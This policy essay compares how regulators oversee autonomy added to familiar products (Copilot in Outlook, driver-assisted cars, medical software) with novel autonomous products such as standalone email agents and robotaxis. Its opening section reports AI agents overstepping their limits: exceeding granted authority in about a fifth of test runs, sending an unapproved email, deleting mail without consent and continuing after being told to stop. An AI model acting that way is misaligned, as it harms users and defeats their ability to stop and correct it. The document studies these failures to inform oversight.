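# Overseeing autonomy added to familiar products and autonomy sold as a new kind of product

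## Two ways autonomy reaches the public, and how to measure a safety gap

An autonomous product carries out a task with little or no human direction along the way. Such products reach the public by two routes. A manufacturer can add autonomy to something that people already own and regulators already know, such as a car, a medical scanner or an office program. A company can also sell something new that acts by itself from the start, such as a driverless taxi or an AI agent (a program that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions through other software). Governments wrote most product-safety rules for things that people operate, so either route can create hazards that the rules don't cover. It is not obvious which route creates more of these hazards, and email illustrates why.

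### One mailbox, two kinds of agent

People who used Outlook, Microsoft's email program, used to send their messages themselves. In March 2026 Microsoft gave more of the work to Copilot, Outlook's AI assistant. *Copilot in Outlook* (Vargas, 2026) describes how a user can go from a request in a chat window to a sent message. The user can also leave standing instructions for meeting invitations, such as declining any with "office hours" in the title. Another feature, Cowork, drafts, answers and sends email, and uses websites by clicking and typing. In this form Copilot is a built-in agent, an AI system that can act and that a company adds to existing software.

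A standalone agent reaches the same mailbox from outside. A company sells or releases it as a separate product, and it works through other people's software and services. 9to5Google reported that Anthropic's Claude can now send, answer and forward messages in Gmail. OpenAI sells personal agents called dots. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) described them as assistants that proactively complete tasks on a user's computer. They take on "ongoing responsibilities" across the user's apps, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*.

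*AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon found in October 2026 that agents exceeded the authority their users had given them in 19.2 percent of test runs. Suppose an agent, whether added to a familiar product or sold as a new kind of product, sends a confidential file to the wrong person. Who would have reviewed the hazard, and who would notice the mistake, stop it and pay for the damage?

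For both kinds of agent, the maker does the reviewing. Microsoft's *Application card* for Cowork describes how the company's teams design and test the product under its own Responsible AI Standard. No regulator had to approve it. Smaller additions are released with even less formality. itelio's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reproduces Microsoft's notice telling administrators that users could soon send Outlook email from Copilot's chat window. The feature was on by default and came with no new administrator controls, and the notice included the remark "No compliance considerations identified." The feature is mild, since it opens an ordinary draft for the user to send. But according to a second notice that itelio republished, in April 2026 Copilot also became able to act in the inbox itself, again by default, for early-access customers outside the EU.

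European law does not clearly separate the two agents either. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) concluded that most agents count as AI systems under the EU AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, but not necessarily as high-risk ones. Most of the Act's duties apply to high-risk systems, and lawmakers have postponed those duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The Act also puts duties on the makers of general-purpose models, and these apply whether the model is built into Outlook or logs in from elsewhere.

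The user or the recipient would probably be the first to notice a failure. Cowork shows each step in the conversation and keeps a history, which helps if somebody reads it. Microsoft's *Get started with Cowork* (2026) describes a thumbs-down button and a feedback form for reporting bad results, both of which go to Microsoft. Failures by standalone agents have tended to become public through users' own posts. The AI Downside's *Instinct's AI Assistant Sent an Email Nobody Approved* (2026) gathers such accounts from early testers of Instinct, an invitation-only assistant. One tester, an investor, described an email sent on her behalf without her approval. These are individual accounts on a small blog, so they are enough to show that the failure happens but not how often.

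The two appear to offer similar controls for stopping the agent. Cowork asks before it sends a message, and the user can pause it mid-step or cancel the task. Claude also asks by default, but the user can turn this off, and Egbon (2026) warned in *Claude can help manage your email inbox* that doing so could create problems. Approval becomes a weaker check on both routes when the agent runs on a schedule. Microsoft lets users give some approvals when they set up a recurring task, which can then run unattended. Google, whose Gemini Agent works inside Gmail, warns in *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps* that a user who is offline may be unable to stop a scheduled action.

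Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had a worse experience in February 2026. She connected OpenClaw, an open-source standalone agent, to her real inbox and told it to suggest deletions but do nothing until she agreed. The same routine had worked for weeks on a test inbox. On the much larger real one, the agent began deleting emails without her approval, apparently because her instruction had dropped out of the model's working memory as it fitted the mail in. It continued after she told it to stop. According to SmarterArticles, she could not halt it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it. Instinct had a different control problem, as one tester found the assistant still bringing up the contents of an inbox hours after revoking its access. This is a particular weakness of standalone agents, because one company runs the mailbox and another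 runs the agent, so revoking access to the mailbox does not delete what the agent's company has already copied.

Both makers place liability on the customer. Microsoft tells users, "You are responsible for actions Copilot takes on your behalf," and OpenAI's *Business terms* make the customer responsible for all activities under its account. These terms govern the relation between company and customer. The person whose confidential file went astray never agreed to them and would have to rely on ordinary liability law. Vogel (2026), in *EqualAI CEO*, wants permission rules in place before an agent acts in anyone's name.

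Adding autonomy to a familiar email program offers only a modest advantage over selling it as a new kind of product, mostly in who can shut it off, because email programs, unlike cars, were already under little oversight. In the United States, no safety agency approves them or orders their recall.

### From the assisted car to the car without controls

A familiar product with added autonomy is one already on the market under existing rules that its maker changes to act with less human direction. A novel autonomous product is one that its maker designs from the start to act without continuous human direction, and existing rules cover no close predecessor. Many products fall between the two. For example, Dots are standalone agents, but OpenAI has enabled them by default in ChatGPT Enterprise, so a firm that bought a chatbot gets an agent through an update.

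The established scale for cars comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body, which sorts driving automation into six levels. At Level 0 the human does all the driving, though the car may give warnings or brake briefly in an emergency. A Level 1 system handles one part of the task, such as keeping to the lane or holding a distance from the car ahead. A Level 2 system, called driver assistance from here on, controls both steering and speed while a human supervises at all times. Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving systems, which perform the whole driving task. Level 3 systems do this under set conditions, and a human must take over on request. Level 4 systems also operate within limits but don't need a human. A Level 5 system could drive everywhere, which no company has yet achieved on public roads.

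The important division is between Levels 2 and 3. Up to Level 2, the human is responsible for watching the road and reacting, even when the car is steering, while from Level 3 up the system is responsible whenever it is engaged. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) assigns levels by the roles the design gives the human and the system, whatever the person actually does, so a driver who stops paying attention is still the driver. The level also applies to the feature in use at a given moment, so one car can be at Level 2 on one stretch of road and at Level 3 on the next.

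SAE International's *Automated Driving* (2014) describes the levels as "technical rather than legal," so crossing from Level 2 to Level 3 does not by itself settle who pays after a crash. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues found in *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (2026) that car buyers, manufacturers and policymakers all use the scale, but that it often fails to match what they understand or need to know. They also concluded that a clearly better scale would be hard to write.

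The assisted car is the plainest example of autonomy added to a familiar product. Level 2 features appeared in ordinary cars in the mid-2010s, and the steering wheel and pedals stayed because the driver needs them. Driverless taxis operate at Level 4, with nobody driving, in cities such as Phoenix and Los Angeles. Most keep the usual controls and so conform to the federal standards for ordinary cars, as the Congressional Research Service explained in *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026). These taxis fall between the two routes because they meet the standards for ordinary cars but are new to anyone crossing the street in front of them.

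The third is the vehicle without manual controls, such as the Tesla Cybercab. Many federal standards assume a driver with a steering wheel and pedals, so a manufacturer that leaves them out may have to petition the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car-safety regulator, for an exemption. An exemption for commercial use covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year. By March 2026 the agency had granted one, to the delivery-vehicle company Nuro, and was considering another, for Zoox's robotaxi. A company may therefore need federal review to remove the steering wheel but not to remove the driver. State permits cover some of this gap, but their requirements vary by state.

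### Stages of oversight and the four tests

Oversight of a dangerous product usually happens in stages, starting with the decision to allow its sale. For aircraft and many medical devices, a regulator makes that decision. US carmakers certify their own vehicles against public standards, and NHTSA checks afterwards. The standards cover seat belts, mirrors and brake hoses in detail but include very little about how well a computer drives. Levels 2 to 4 still lack a standardized method of safety evaluation, according to the Congressional Research Service. By March 2026, NHTSA had finished one of the eleven rules on automated vehicles it had taken up since 2018, and that rule concerns protecting occupants in a crash.

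The next stage, after the sale, is incident reporting. Since 2021 NHTSA has required manufacturers to report certain crashes in which a driver-assistance or automated driving system was in use within the 30 seconds before the crash. Reports and complaints can lead to an investigation, which generally takes 4 to 18 months. If the agency finds a defect, it can require a recall, and the manufacturer must then notify owners and pay for the remedy, which is sometimes an over-the-air software update. The last stage is liability, which state law largely governs in the United States.

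Each stage answers a different question about a hazard, and the questions carry over to products that have never had a regulator.

| Test | Question | Stage behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Review | Did anyone assess the hazard before release? | Approval or self-certification; standards |
| Detection | Do reports of harm reach someone who can act on them? | Incident reporting; investigation |
| Correction | Can someone stop or fix the product, and how fast? | Recall, software update, shutdown |
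| Redress | Is someone liable for the harm? | Liability law and insurance |

Applying them takes some judgment. A maker's private assessment counts as review, but it counts for less than one outsiders can check, because nobody else can tell which hazards it covered. A complaint that goes viral can expose a problem, but only by luck. How quickly a problem must be corrected depends on the harm. A recall after several months still protects everyone who has not yet encountered the defect, but a sent email can't be retrieved after a few seconds, so for the individual user a stop button matters more than a later patch. A contract that makes the user responsible provides no redress when the user is also the one who suffers the loss.

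A safety gap is a hazard that fails one or more of these tests. The question is whether hazards of similar severity fail more of the tests, or fail them more badly, when autonomy is added to a familiar product than when it is sold as a new one. The comparison has to hold severity constant because a misdirected email that fails all four tests can still matter less than a fatal braking flaw that fails only the first.

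A safety gap is a failure of oversight, not a measure of danger. An estimated 39,345 people died in US traffic crashes in 2024, yet the ordinary car does fairly well on the tests because it has standards, a regulator that can force a recall, and established practice for assigning blame. Outlook's automatic replies to invitations may never have hurt anybody, but no outside body checked them or collects complaints about them. Raw counts can therefore mislead. A product may have many recalls because people watch it closely, or no recorded harm because nobody keeps records.

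No single kind of evidence gets around that difficulty. Theory can explain why a regulator might approve a change to a familiar product with little scrutiny, but not how often this happens. Legal texts set out duties that companies may not perform. Experiments can isolate how well people supervise a machine, but the participants are usually volunteers who know they are being studied. Field data come closest to actual harm, but calculating a rate also requires exposure, meaning the number of miles, flights or procedures over which the harms occurred. Even rates per mile can mislead, because driverless taxis operate in limited areas and miles driven before a software update reflect a version no longer in use.

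The remaining sources are more selective. Accident investigators can establish a cause in great detail, but they take up few cases. Product audits, such as the entry on *ChatGPT Agent* in the AI Agent Index, depend largely on what developers publish, so a blank may mean either that a company ran no safety test or that it didn't publish the results. Enforcement records give dates, which allow a reasonable estimate of how long a regulator took to act once it knew of a problem, but they omit harms that never came to a regulator's attention.

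## Why law treats changed products and new products differently

### Standards for old risks, screening for new ones

American safety law is generally harder on new hazards than on old ones. Peter Huber, an engineer and lawyer, explained why in two 1983 articles. The longer one, in the Virginia Law Review, surveyed the statutes and named the pattern the old-new division. The shorter one, *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation* (Huber, 1983), described two ways of regulating. Under standard-setting, a company can operate without prior permission until an agency tells it to change something. Under screening, it needs permission before it starts. Congress mostly sets standards for products already in use and screens new ones. Cars, for example, have to meet standards, while aircraft need a licence.

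The procedure decides who loses when nobody knows how dangerous something is. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that the federal workplace-safety agency had to show a significant risk before it could limit benzene in workplaces. But the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can refuse a new food additive merely because the maker hasn't proved it safe. A company also loses sales while it waits for a licence, but saves compliance costs while it waits for a standard. Standard-setting laws also tend to limit what an agency can make an industry spend. The Court upheld a cotton-dust standard that, by the workplace-safety agency's estimate, would leave 15 percent of textile workers with a lung disease, because anything stricter would have cost the industry too much.

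Huber thought regulators are stricter with new hazards than with old ones mainly because of politics. Cleaning up an old hazard costs identifiable companies money and takes away products that people are used to. When a regulator keeps a new product off the market, the people who would have benefited usually never find out. Huber doubted that the difference arises because regulators know less about new hazards, since they also know surprisingly little about asbestos and wood fires.

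Huber compared old products with new ones, but a familiar product with added autonomy is partly old and partly new. How the law treats it depends on the review trigger, the legal test for whether a change to an approved product needs a new assessment. If the law treats an assisted car as the same old car, the autonomy enters the market under the old car's rules, and the regulator has to find fault with it afterwards. A maker that wants to avoid screening therefore has a reason to present a new capability as a change to something it already sells.

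The theory also assumes that an agency is screening new products. In *Regulating Disruptive Innovation*, Cortez (2014) studied products that fall within an agency's jurisdiction but don't fit its rules. Some scholars advise agencies to respond with guidance and warning letters until they understand the products better. Cortez argued that this temporary caution can become permanently weak regulation, which often changes only after a tragedy. His main example was the FDA's policy on computerized medical devices, which was about 25 years old and had become outdated as computing changed radically. The Federal Communications Commission also began with informal threats about the internet, but it soon turned them into binding rules. A new product can thus face strict screening or hardly any, depending on whether an agency has the power to screen it and uses that power.

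### Grandfathering

Lawmakers often exempt existing products entirely from a new rule, a practice known as grandfathering. Stavins (2005), in *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*, treated it as the most common form of a wider pattern in which machines that enter service later face stricter rules. Two respectable reasons for this are that building a pollution filter into a new plant is often cheaper than fitting one to an old plant, and that it seems unfair to change the rules after someone has invested. A less respectable reason is that existing firms profit from rules that make it expensive for competitors to enter.

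Rules that apply only to new equipment encourage people to keep old equipment. In Stavins's simplest model, a firm runs a machine until the rising cost of maintaining it equals the net revenue it brings in. Such a rule makes new machines more expensive, so firms buy them only if each machine earns more. Those higher earnings also make it worthwhile to keep repairing old machines. If the old machines are dirtier, a stricter rule can increase pollution for a while.

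Something like this happened with cars. Stavins cites an estimate by the economist Howard Gruenspecht that the 1981 emission standards cut new-car sales by 2 to 5 percent over five years. Carbon monoxide emissions were about 1 percent higher over the first four years than they would have been without the standards, but 4.5 percent lower by 1990, so the perverse effect was temporary. The effect can last longer for equipment that stays in use longer. One study found that environmental regulation had raised the age of power plants by more than 22 percent, although it mostly found no significant effect of age on emissions.

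Grandfathering also needs a rule for when an old plant has changed so much that it should lose its exemption. Under New Source Review, the US permit program for large sources of air pollution, an existing plant keeps its exemption until it makes a major modification that increases emissions. Nash and Revesz (2007), in *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation*, pointed out that old plants gain a further advantage if they can modernize without meeting the standards for new ones. But if the trigger is strict, an owner may put off a useful upgrade to keep the exemption. The evidence for this effect is mixed. *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* reports some signs that the risk of enforcement reduced investment in old coal plants, but no discernible effect on how they operated.

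A power company can avoid review by leaving its plant alone. A software maker has a different incentive, because its customers expect improvements and updates cost little to distribute. It is therefore more likely to keep changing its product in steps that don't count as making a new one.

### How small changes add up

Suppose each update to a product raises its risk by 10 percent, and a regulator reviews any update that raises risk by 25 percent or more. Whether an update is reviewed depends on the reference version, the earlier version the regulator compares it with.

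| Update | Risk (original = 1.00) | Rise over the previous version | Rise over the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1.21 | 10% | 21% |
| 3 | 1.33 | 10% | 33% |
| 8 | 2.14 | 10% | 114% |

If the reference is always the previous version, no update ever triggers a review. After eight updates that each raise the risk by 10 percent, the risk is 2.14 times the original, and the maker has complied with the rule throughout. If the reference stays fixed at the original, the third update triggers a review. If the approved third version then becomes the new reference, the sixth update triggers another. A fixed reference guarantees a review before the unreviewed increase reaches 25 percent, but it doesn't guarantee a low risk, since the regulator could approve every version.

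The example assumes that risk is a single number, that the maker can measure it before release and reports it honestly, and that each update multiplies the risk left by the previous one. The third assumption matters least. If each update instead added a tenth of the original risk, the third update would still trigger review when compared with a fixed reference, and the total risk after eight updates would be 1.8 times the original.

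Measurement is a bigger problem. If a product injures about 100 people a year, a 10 percent increase means ten more injuries, and chance alone commonly moves the count by that much from one year to the next. An honest maker could examine each update and find nothing, although the doubling after eight such updates would be obvious. So a moving reference rewards makers who split up their changes on purpose, and it also means that makers look for harm one update at a time, when it is hardest to detect.

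Real updates can also lower risk. If increases of 10 percent alternate with cuts of 10 percent, risk after eight updates is about 4 percent below the original. Neither reference triggers a review, and none is needed. The order of updates can matter, however. Suppose the first update cuts risk by 30 percent and every later one raises it by 10 percent. If the regulator measures from the original, there is no review until the seventh increase, when risk has almost doubled from its low point. The regulator could instead measure from the safest version so far, which would bring the review forward to the third increase. But the product would still be safer than the original at that point, and its maker would face a review only because it had earlier made the product safer.

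A single figure for total risk can also hide an increase in one hazard when another decreases. Suppose half of a car's risk falls on its occupants and half on pedestrians. An update that cuts the occupants' risk by 40 percent and raises the pedestrians' risk by 40 percent leaves the total unchanged.

Air-pollution law has faced most of these problems. In 2003 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decided that a plant could replace equipment without review if the new parts did the same job and cost no more than 20 percent of the value of the unit they belonged to. The exemption applied even if emissions rose, provided that the plant stayed within its legal limits and kept its basic design. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck the rule down in *State of New York v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006) because the statute covers "any physical change" that increases emissions.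 The rule had used the price of the parts as a stand-in for harm, but a cheap part can do a lot of harm, and so can a small software update.

The agency has also tried to stop owners from dividing one large project into several small ones. The EPA's *Prevention of Significant Deterioration (PSD) and Nonattainment New Source Review (NNSR)* (2018) kept a policy of adding changes together when they have a substantial technical or economic connection. The policy presumes that changes three or more years apart are separate. It covers an owner who splits up a plan, but it wouldn't cover eight unrelated updates that each make a product slightly worse. A second step in the program counts other increases and decreases at the plant over five years, but only for a project that is already significant by itself, and no change in the worked example would be.

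For AI software, it can be hard even to identify the reference version. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own AI models. Most published safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to check that the model answering a customer was the one the company had tested. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, kept one model name in service from May 2024 while replacing the model behind it several times. Abraham and Bucknall looked only at what outsiders can see, so a company might keep better records in private. They noted that aviation and medical-device regulators already have formal rules for changes, while AI rules rarely tie terms such as "material change" to a clear threshold.

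European law comes closer to using a fixed reference point. The EU AI Act measures a high-risk system against its original conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, and a substantial modification, meaning a large enough unplanned change, requires a new assessment (Ferrario, *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, 2026). Ferrario's example is a hospital triage program that its maker retrains overnight for a month. Its accuracy holds steady, but clinicians find its explanations increasingly useless, and they disagree with the maker about whether it is still the same system. Planned changes don't count as substantial modifications, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) applies this to agents whose behaviour adapts in ways the maker anticipated. The Act's separate regime for general-purpose models gives companies more discretion. According to *Internal Deployment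 Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), which is about systems that companies use internally, gains in capability may escape reassessment if the company calls each step immaterial.

### The case for the familiar product

The arithmetic leaves out the knowledge and experience that come with a familiar product. When a carmaker adds automatic steering, the regulator already knows who made the car and how to order a recall. Inspectors know how the brakes should behave, and years of crash records provide a baseline for the new version. It is also easier to trace a fault to one small update and reverse that update than to work out what is wrong with an entirely new machine. A novel product may come from a start-up that has never handled a recall and may no longer exist by the time an injured person sues. Even Huber, who disliked the old-new division, thought existing products made good benchmarks, because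 comparing two risks is easier than deciding whether something is safe in the abstract.

Strict screening can also keep out products that are safer than those in use. In Huber's example, a pesticide that costs $20 million to test and would earn $19 million never reaches the regulator, however safe it is. The FDA took ten years to approve the sweetener aspartame, and finding it safer than saccharin, which was already on sale, would not have been enough for approval. More recently, Rogers's *Regulating the Innovators* studied types of medical device that the FDA had moved from its strictest class to the middle one. Patent filings and submissions to the agency rose by 140 to 315 percent relative to comparison groups. The size of the increase suggests that strict screening had been holding back a great deal of innovation, though more submissions don't necessarily mean safer patients. If driverless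 cars turn out to crash less than people do, a long approval process could score well on the review test and still lead to more deaths by delaying the cars.

Some scholars would reduce the difference between the routes instead of choosing one. Biber, Light and colleagues (2017), in *Regulating Business Innovation as Policy Disruption*, proposed that regulators be neutral by default between established firms and innovators. Revesz and Westfahl Kong (2011), in *Regulatory Change and Optimal Transition Relief*, argued for setting the rule for newcomers together with the exemption for existing firms. A strict standard achieves little if the exemption keeps out the newcomers who would have to meet it.

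Novelty also attracts scrutiny. Huber thought that strict regulation could lead to stricter regulation, because the public takes it as a sign that a product is dangerous and demands more. In *The Bhopalization of American Tort Law*, he wrote that new technologies are on average safer than those they displace but get much closer attention from regulators. This attention may be unfair to the maker, but it makes hazards harder to overlook.

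Much of the disagreement is about whether experience with the old product still applies after the change. Decades of records on cars that people drive are a good guide to how brakes fail, but they are much less useful for judging how well a driver watches a car that steers itself. Researchers have to establish that through experiments on human supervision. The more a change alters who does the task, the less useful the old data are, even if the product looks the same.

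### What each side predicts

Both arguments are plausible, and each implies something different about the four tests.

| Test | If added autonomy leaves the larger gaps | If novel products leave the larger gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Review | Autonomy arrives in updates that trigger no outside assessment, while novel products wait for permission | Existing rules catch the main hazards of a change, while novel products go on sale where no rule applies |
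| Detection | Reports blame the user or disappear among ordinary failures | Established reporting systems pick up the harm, while nobody collects reports on novel products |
| Correction | The regulator must prove a defect while the product stays in use | The regulator can order a recall, while no agency has clear power over the novel product |
| Redress | The person nominally in charge takes the blame | A known, insured maker pays, while victims of a novel product struggle to find anyone who will |

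Huber's theory predicts closer review of new products than of changed ones if a regulator screens new products and measures changes to old ones against the previous version. But it gives no reason to expect much difference in review when nobody screens either, as with most office software.

Incident counts alone can't establish how well harms are detected if people are more likely to report incidents involving novel products. It would be more informative to measure what share of known harms reached a regulator, and whether the reports recorded that the autonomous feature was on.

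The useful measure of correction is the time from the first credible report to a working fix. Software updates complicate the prediction because they let small risks accumulate but also let a maker repair every unit within days. The familiar product would take longer to fix only if its maker or regulator was slow to accept that the feature was at fault.

Injured people may struggle to get compensation whether autonomy is added to a familiar product or sold as a new kind of product. Courts normally compensate only people who can prove that a product harmed them, which is difficult when a person and a machine shared the task. Huber doubted that American injury law provided either useful deterrence or fair compensation for hazards that affect many people. If that is also true of autonomous products, removing the human driver or user would make it clearer whom to sue but would not make compensation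 much more likely.

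## What the law requires when an approved product gains autonomy

An aircraft manufacturer needs permission from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, to automate part of a pilot's job, while an American carmaker can send software that automates part of a driver's job to its customers overnight. The two industries' review triggers differ in what counts as a change, which reference version it is measured against, who decides, and what the company then has to show.

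### Aircraft

The FAA approves each aircraft design by issuing a type certificate. Until the early 1940s, a company that put a different engine in an approved airplane had to apply for a new certificate and meet the standards then in force. This was a light burden because the standards hardly changed from year to year. Once the standards began to change quickly, the FAA's predecessor required a new certificate only for quite extensive design changes and let other changes go ahead under the original standards.

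By the 1990s, manufacturers were producing fewer completely new designs, and some airplanes in production had evolved from models approved 25 years earlier. The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2000) described how small changes could add up to a very different aircraft that had not met all the standards introduced since the original approval. The rules of the time did not let the agency require compliance with newer standards simply to make a changed aircraft safer.

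The 2000 rule reversed the default, so a company that changes a design must now meet the standards in force on the day it applies, unless an exception covers the change. The current text, eCFR's *Designation of applicable regulations*, lets the FAA accept older standards when it finds that a change is not significant, for parts the change doesn't affect, or where the newer standard would add little safety or be impractical. When the FAA decides whether a change is significant, it must also consider all earlier relevant design changes, so a manufacturer gains little by splitting a big change into small ones.

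A change is automatically significant if the aircraft no longer keeps its general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind the original certification are no longer valid. New software will rarely change the configuration or construction, so the test of assumptions matters more for autonomy. Suppose the FAA certified an airplane on the assumption that the pilot would notice a certain failure and correct it within seconds. Software that takes over the task could undermine that assumption without changing any visible part. But the test only helps if someone recognizes that the assumption has changed, which became a central issue after the 737 MAX crashes.

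The FAA can also write special conditions for a novel design feature that current standards don't adequately cover, even when the rest of the aircraft is decades old. A company must apply for a new type certificate if its change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate nearly the whole aircraft again, according to eCFR's *Changes requiring a new type certificate*.

The agency argued in 2000 against applying every new standard to the whole aircraft, because redesigning unaffected areas could be unreasonably costly and unforeseen development problems could even make the aircraft less safe. A part with a long and acceptable service record may be better left alone. The agency made an exception where the service record had no bearing on the new standard, which is often the case for automation that changes the pilot's job.

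In 2012 the FAA narrowed the wording of the rule. Read literally, the 2000 version required a company to show that the entire "changed product" met the applicable standards. *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2012) limited this requirement to the change and the areas it affects, which the FAA said had been its practice all along. An affected area can be some distance from the change. A new cargo door may alter the load on the floor elsewhere, and more powerful engines may require the company to establish new minimum control speeds.

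Transport Canada, the Canadian regulator, feared that the FAA's amendment to its rules for changed products would lead authorities to judge several changes one at a time and miss their total effect. Boeing worried that it would add paperwork. In *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013), the FAA replied that the amendment limited only what a company has to show, not which standards it has to meet. The agency would still judge the significance of changes for the aircraft as a whole and count earlier changes.

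That answers Transport Canada's legal point, but it can be hard to say where the affected area ends. In the FAA's example, a company that changes a seat fitting has to re-examine the seat's structure but not its fabric. Software is harder to divide up this way. A new automatic function may share sensors with other systems, and it may add an alarm when the pilot is already dealing with several. If the company leaves the pilot's workload out of the affected area, nobody has to test it again. The FAA Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee (2026) recommended updating the examples that guide these decisions.

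### Medical devices

Most moderate-risk medical devices reach the US market through a procedure called 510(k). The manufacturer must show the FDA that its device is substantially equivalent to a predicate, meaning a device already legally on sale. The two must have the same intended use. Their technology can differ, but only if the differences raise no new kinds of safety questions and the evidence shows that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. The predicate can be another company's product, and the FDA may have cleared it by comparison with a still older device. After a series of clearances, a new device can therefore be very different from the first one, even though the FDA reviewed every step.

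A manufacturer that changes a cleared device needs a new clearance if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if the intended use changes in a major way. The manufacturer first decides for itself whether a change meets this test. If it concludes that no submission is necessary, it keeps a record of its reasoning, which the FDA may not see until an inspection. In its guidance, the FDA tells companies to compare the device with the most recently cleared version and to consider all changes since then together. Small changes therefore add up until they trigger a submission, and later changes are then compared with the newly cleared version.

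The intended-use test is good at detecting added autonomy. Suppose a program marks suspicious areas on chest scans for a radiologist to check, and its maker updates it to issue reports on healthy-looking scans by itself. Even if the underlying model is unchanged, the program now replaces the radiologist's reading of those scans instead of assisting with it. The maker would very probably need a new submission, and its own earlier version might no longer be an acceptable predicate.

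A device of low or moderate risk can go through De Novo review if it has no suitable predicate, meaning an older device the FDA can compare it with. The FDA assesses whether the device's benefits outweigh its risks and sets the controls that such devices will need. In 2018 the agency used this route for IDx-DR, a program that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina without a clinician interpreting them. The company had tested it on 900 patients at primary care clinics. Once the FDA has authorized such a device, later manufacturers can use it as a predicate instead of going through De Novo themselves. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, a stricter process that requires the manufacturer to prove safety and effectiveness directly.

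AI software complicates all of these routes because companies want to retrain it often. In 2022 Congress let the FDA approve some changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a company should describe the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their likely effects. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the company can then make those changes without a new submission. Plans are available under 510(k), De Novo and premarket approval.

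McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* noted that predetermined change control plans cover significant modifications that would otherwise need a new submission. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) described the changes as pre-authorized. The FDA therefore reviews the method for making and testing changes in advance, rather than each changed product. Suppose a plan allows a company to release a retrained version of its scan reader if that version finds at least 95 percent of tumors in a fixed set of test images. The FDA can ask whether 95 percent is enough and whether the images represent the patients, but it won't see the version that passes the test two years later, when hospitals may be using different scanners.

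A plan is better suited to improving a device at its existing task than to making it more independent. Taking the radiologist out of the process would change the intended use, which a plan can't authorize. To address the risk of drift, Congress allowed only the version that the FDA cleared, before any planned changes, to serve as a predicate for later devices.

### Cars

US carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, so there is no government approval to reopen when they update a vehicle. The federal vehicle-safety law of 1966 requires the standards to be objective, which in practice means tests with a definite pass or fail. None of them tests how well a Level 2 system steers through traffic or checks that the driver is paying attention. A carmaker can therefore truthfully certify a car with driver assistance without showing the government anything about the assistance.

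The standards also apply only up to a vehicle's first sale. If a carmaker sends an update that adds automatic lane changing to three-year-old cars, it doesn't certify them again. It isn't allowed to knowingly disable equipment that a standard required, but adding a capability rarely does that. The update could change what the driver does for most of a journey, and the carmaker would not have to submit any documents beforehand.

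NHTSA's main power over such an update is its authority over defects. A manufacturer that identifies a safety defect has five working days to report it to the agency. This duty covers software as well as parts and applies even if the car meets every standard. If a manufacturer denies that there is a defect and refuses to recall the car, the agency has to prove its case in court.

The courts have interpreted "defect" in a way that can apply to driver assistance even when drivers misuse it. In 1975 the D.C. Circuit considered wheels that had broken on General Motors pickup trucks, in many cases after owners had overloaded the trucks with camper bodies. The court held that failures could count toward a defect even when the owner had abused the vehicle, provided the abuse was ordinary and foreseeable. A carmaker therefore can't dismiss a defect claim just by pointing out that the driver should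 have been watching the road. If it could foresee that many drivers would stop watching, the design that allowed this may be defective. NHTSA took the same view of automated technology in its 2016 guidance.

This authority covers a car sold with driver assistance, a car that gained it through an update and a driverless taxi. But NHTSA usually needs evidence from crashes or complaints to use it, so American law relies almost entirely on detection and correction. Under the review test, the updated car does no better than an entirely new product and may do worse, because a vehicle without a steering wheel needs an exemption.

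In Europe, a national authority must approve a vehicle type before it can be sold, and that approval is valid across the EU. Since September 2024, UN Regulation 171 has covered Level 2 systems, which it calls driver control assistance systems. The United States doesn't take part in the agreement behind the regulation. The manufacturer has to show that the system monitors whether the driver is engaged and escalates its warnings if the driver is not. If the driver still doesn't respond, the system must bring the car to a controlled stop. The authority examines the manufacturer's safety documentation and tests the car on a track and on public roads. After approval, the manufacturer must monitor the system in use and report safety-critical events to the authority.

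An update can reopen the approval, because the manufacturer must notify the authority of any modification that affects the approved type. The authority then decides whether the existing approval can stand, perhaps with an extension, or whether to require more tests. A companion rule, UN Regulation 156, requires manufacturers to have an audited process for checking whether each software update affects anything the authority approved. So the manufacturer makes the first judgment, as with medical devices, but outsiders have examined its process.

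The European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group in Brussels, has criticized the direction of these rules. It argues that more capable assistance tempts drivers to rely on it too much, and it has objected to allowing cars to start maneuvers themselves without independent evidence that this is safe. Even if an authority reviews every update, it will approve one that divides the driving unsafely between car and driver if the rules permit that division. Still, a European authority can ask for evidence about driver monitoring before a system goes on sale, and NHTSA cannot.

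### Trading

US stock trading rules offer an alternative to the review trigger. Many firms trade through software that places orders by itself. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the markets regulator, regulates how orders are sent, and the law doesn't require it to approve the software or its updates. The SEC's 2010 market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, applies to any broker with direct access to an exchange, including one that lets customers trade through its connection.

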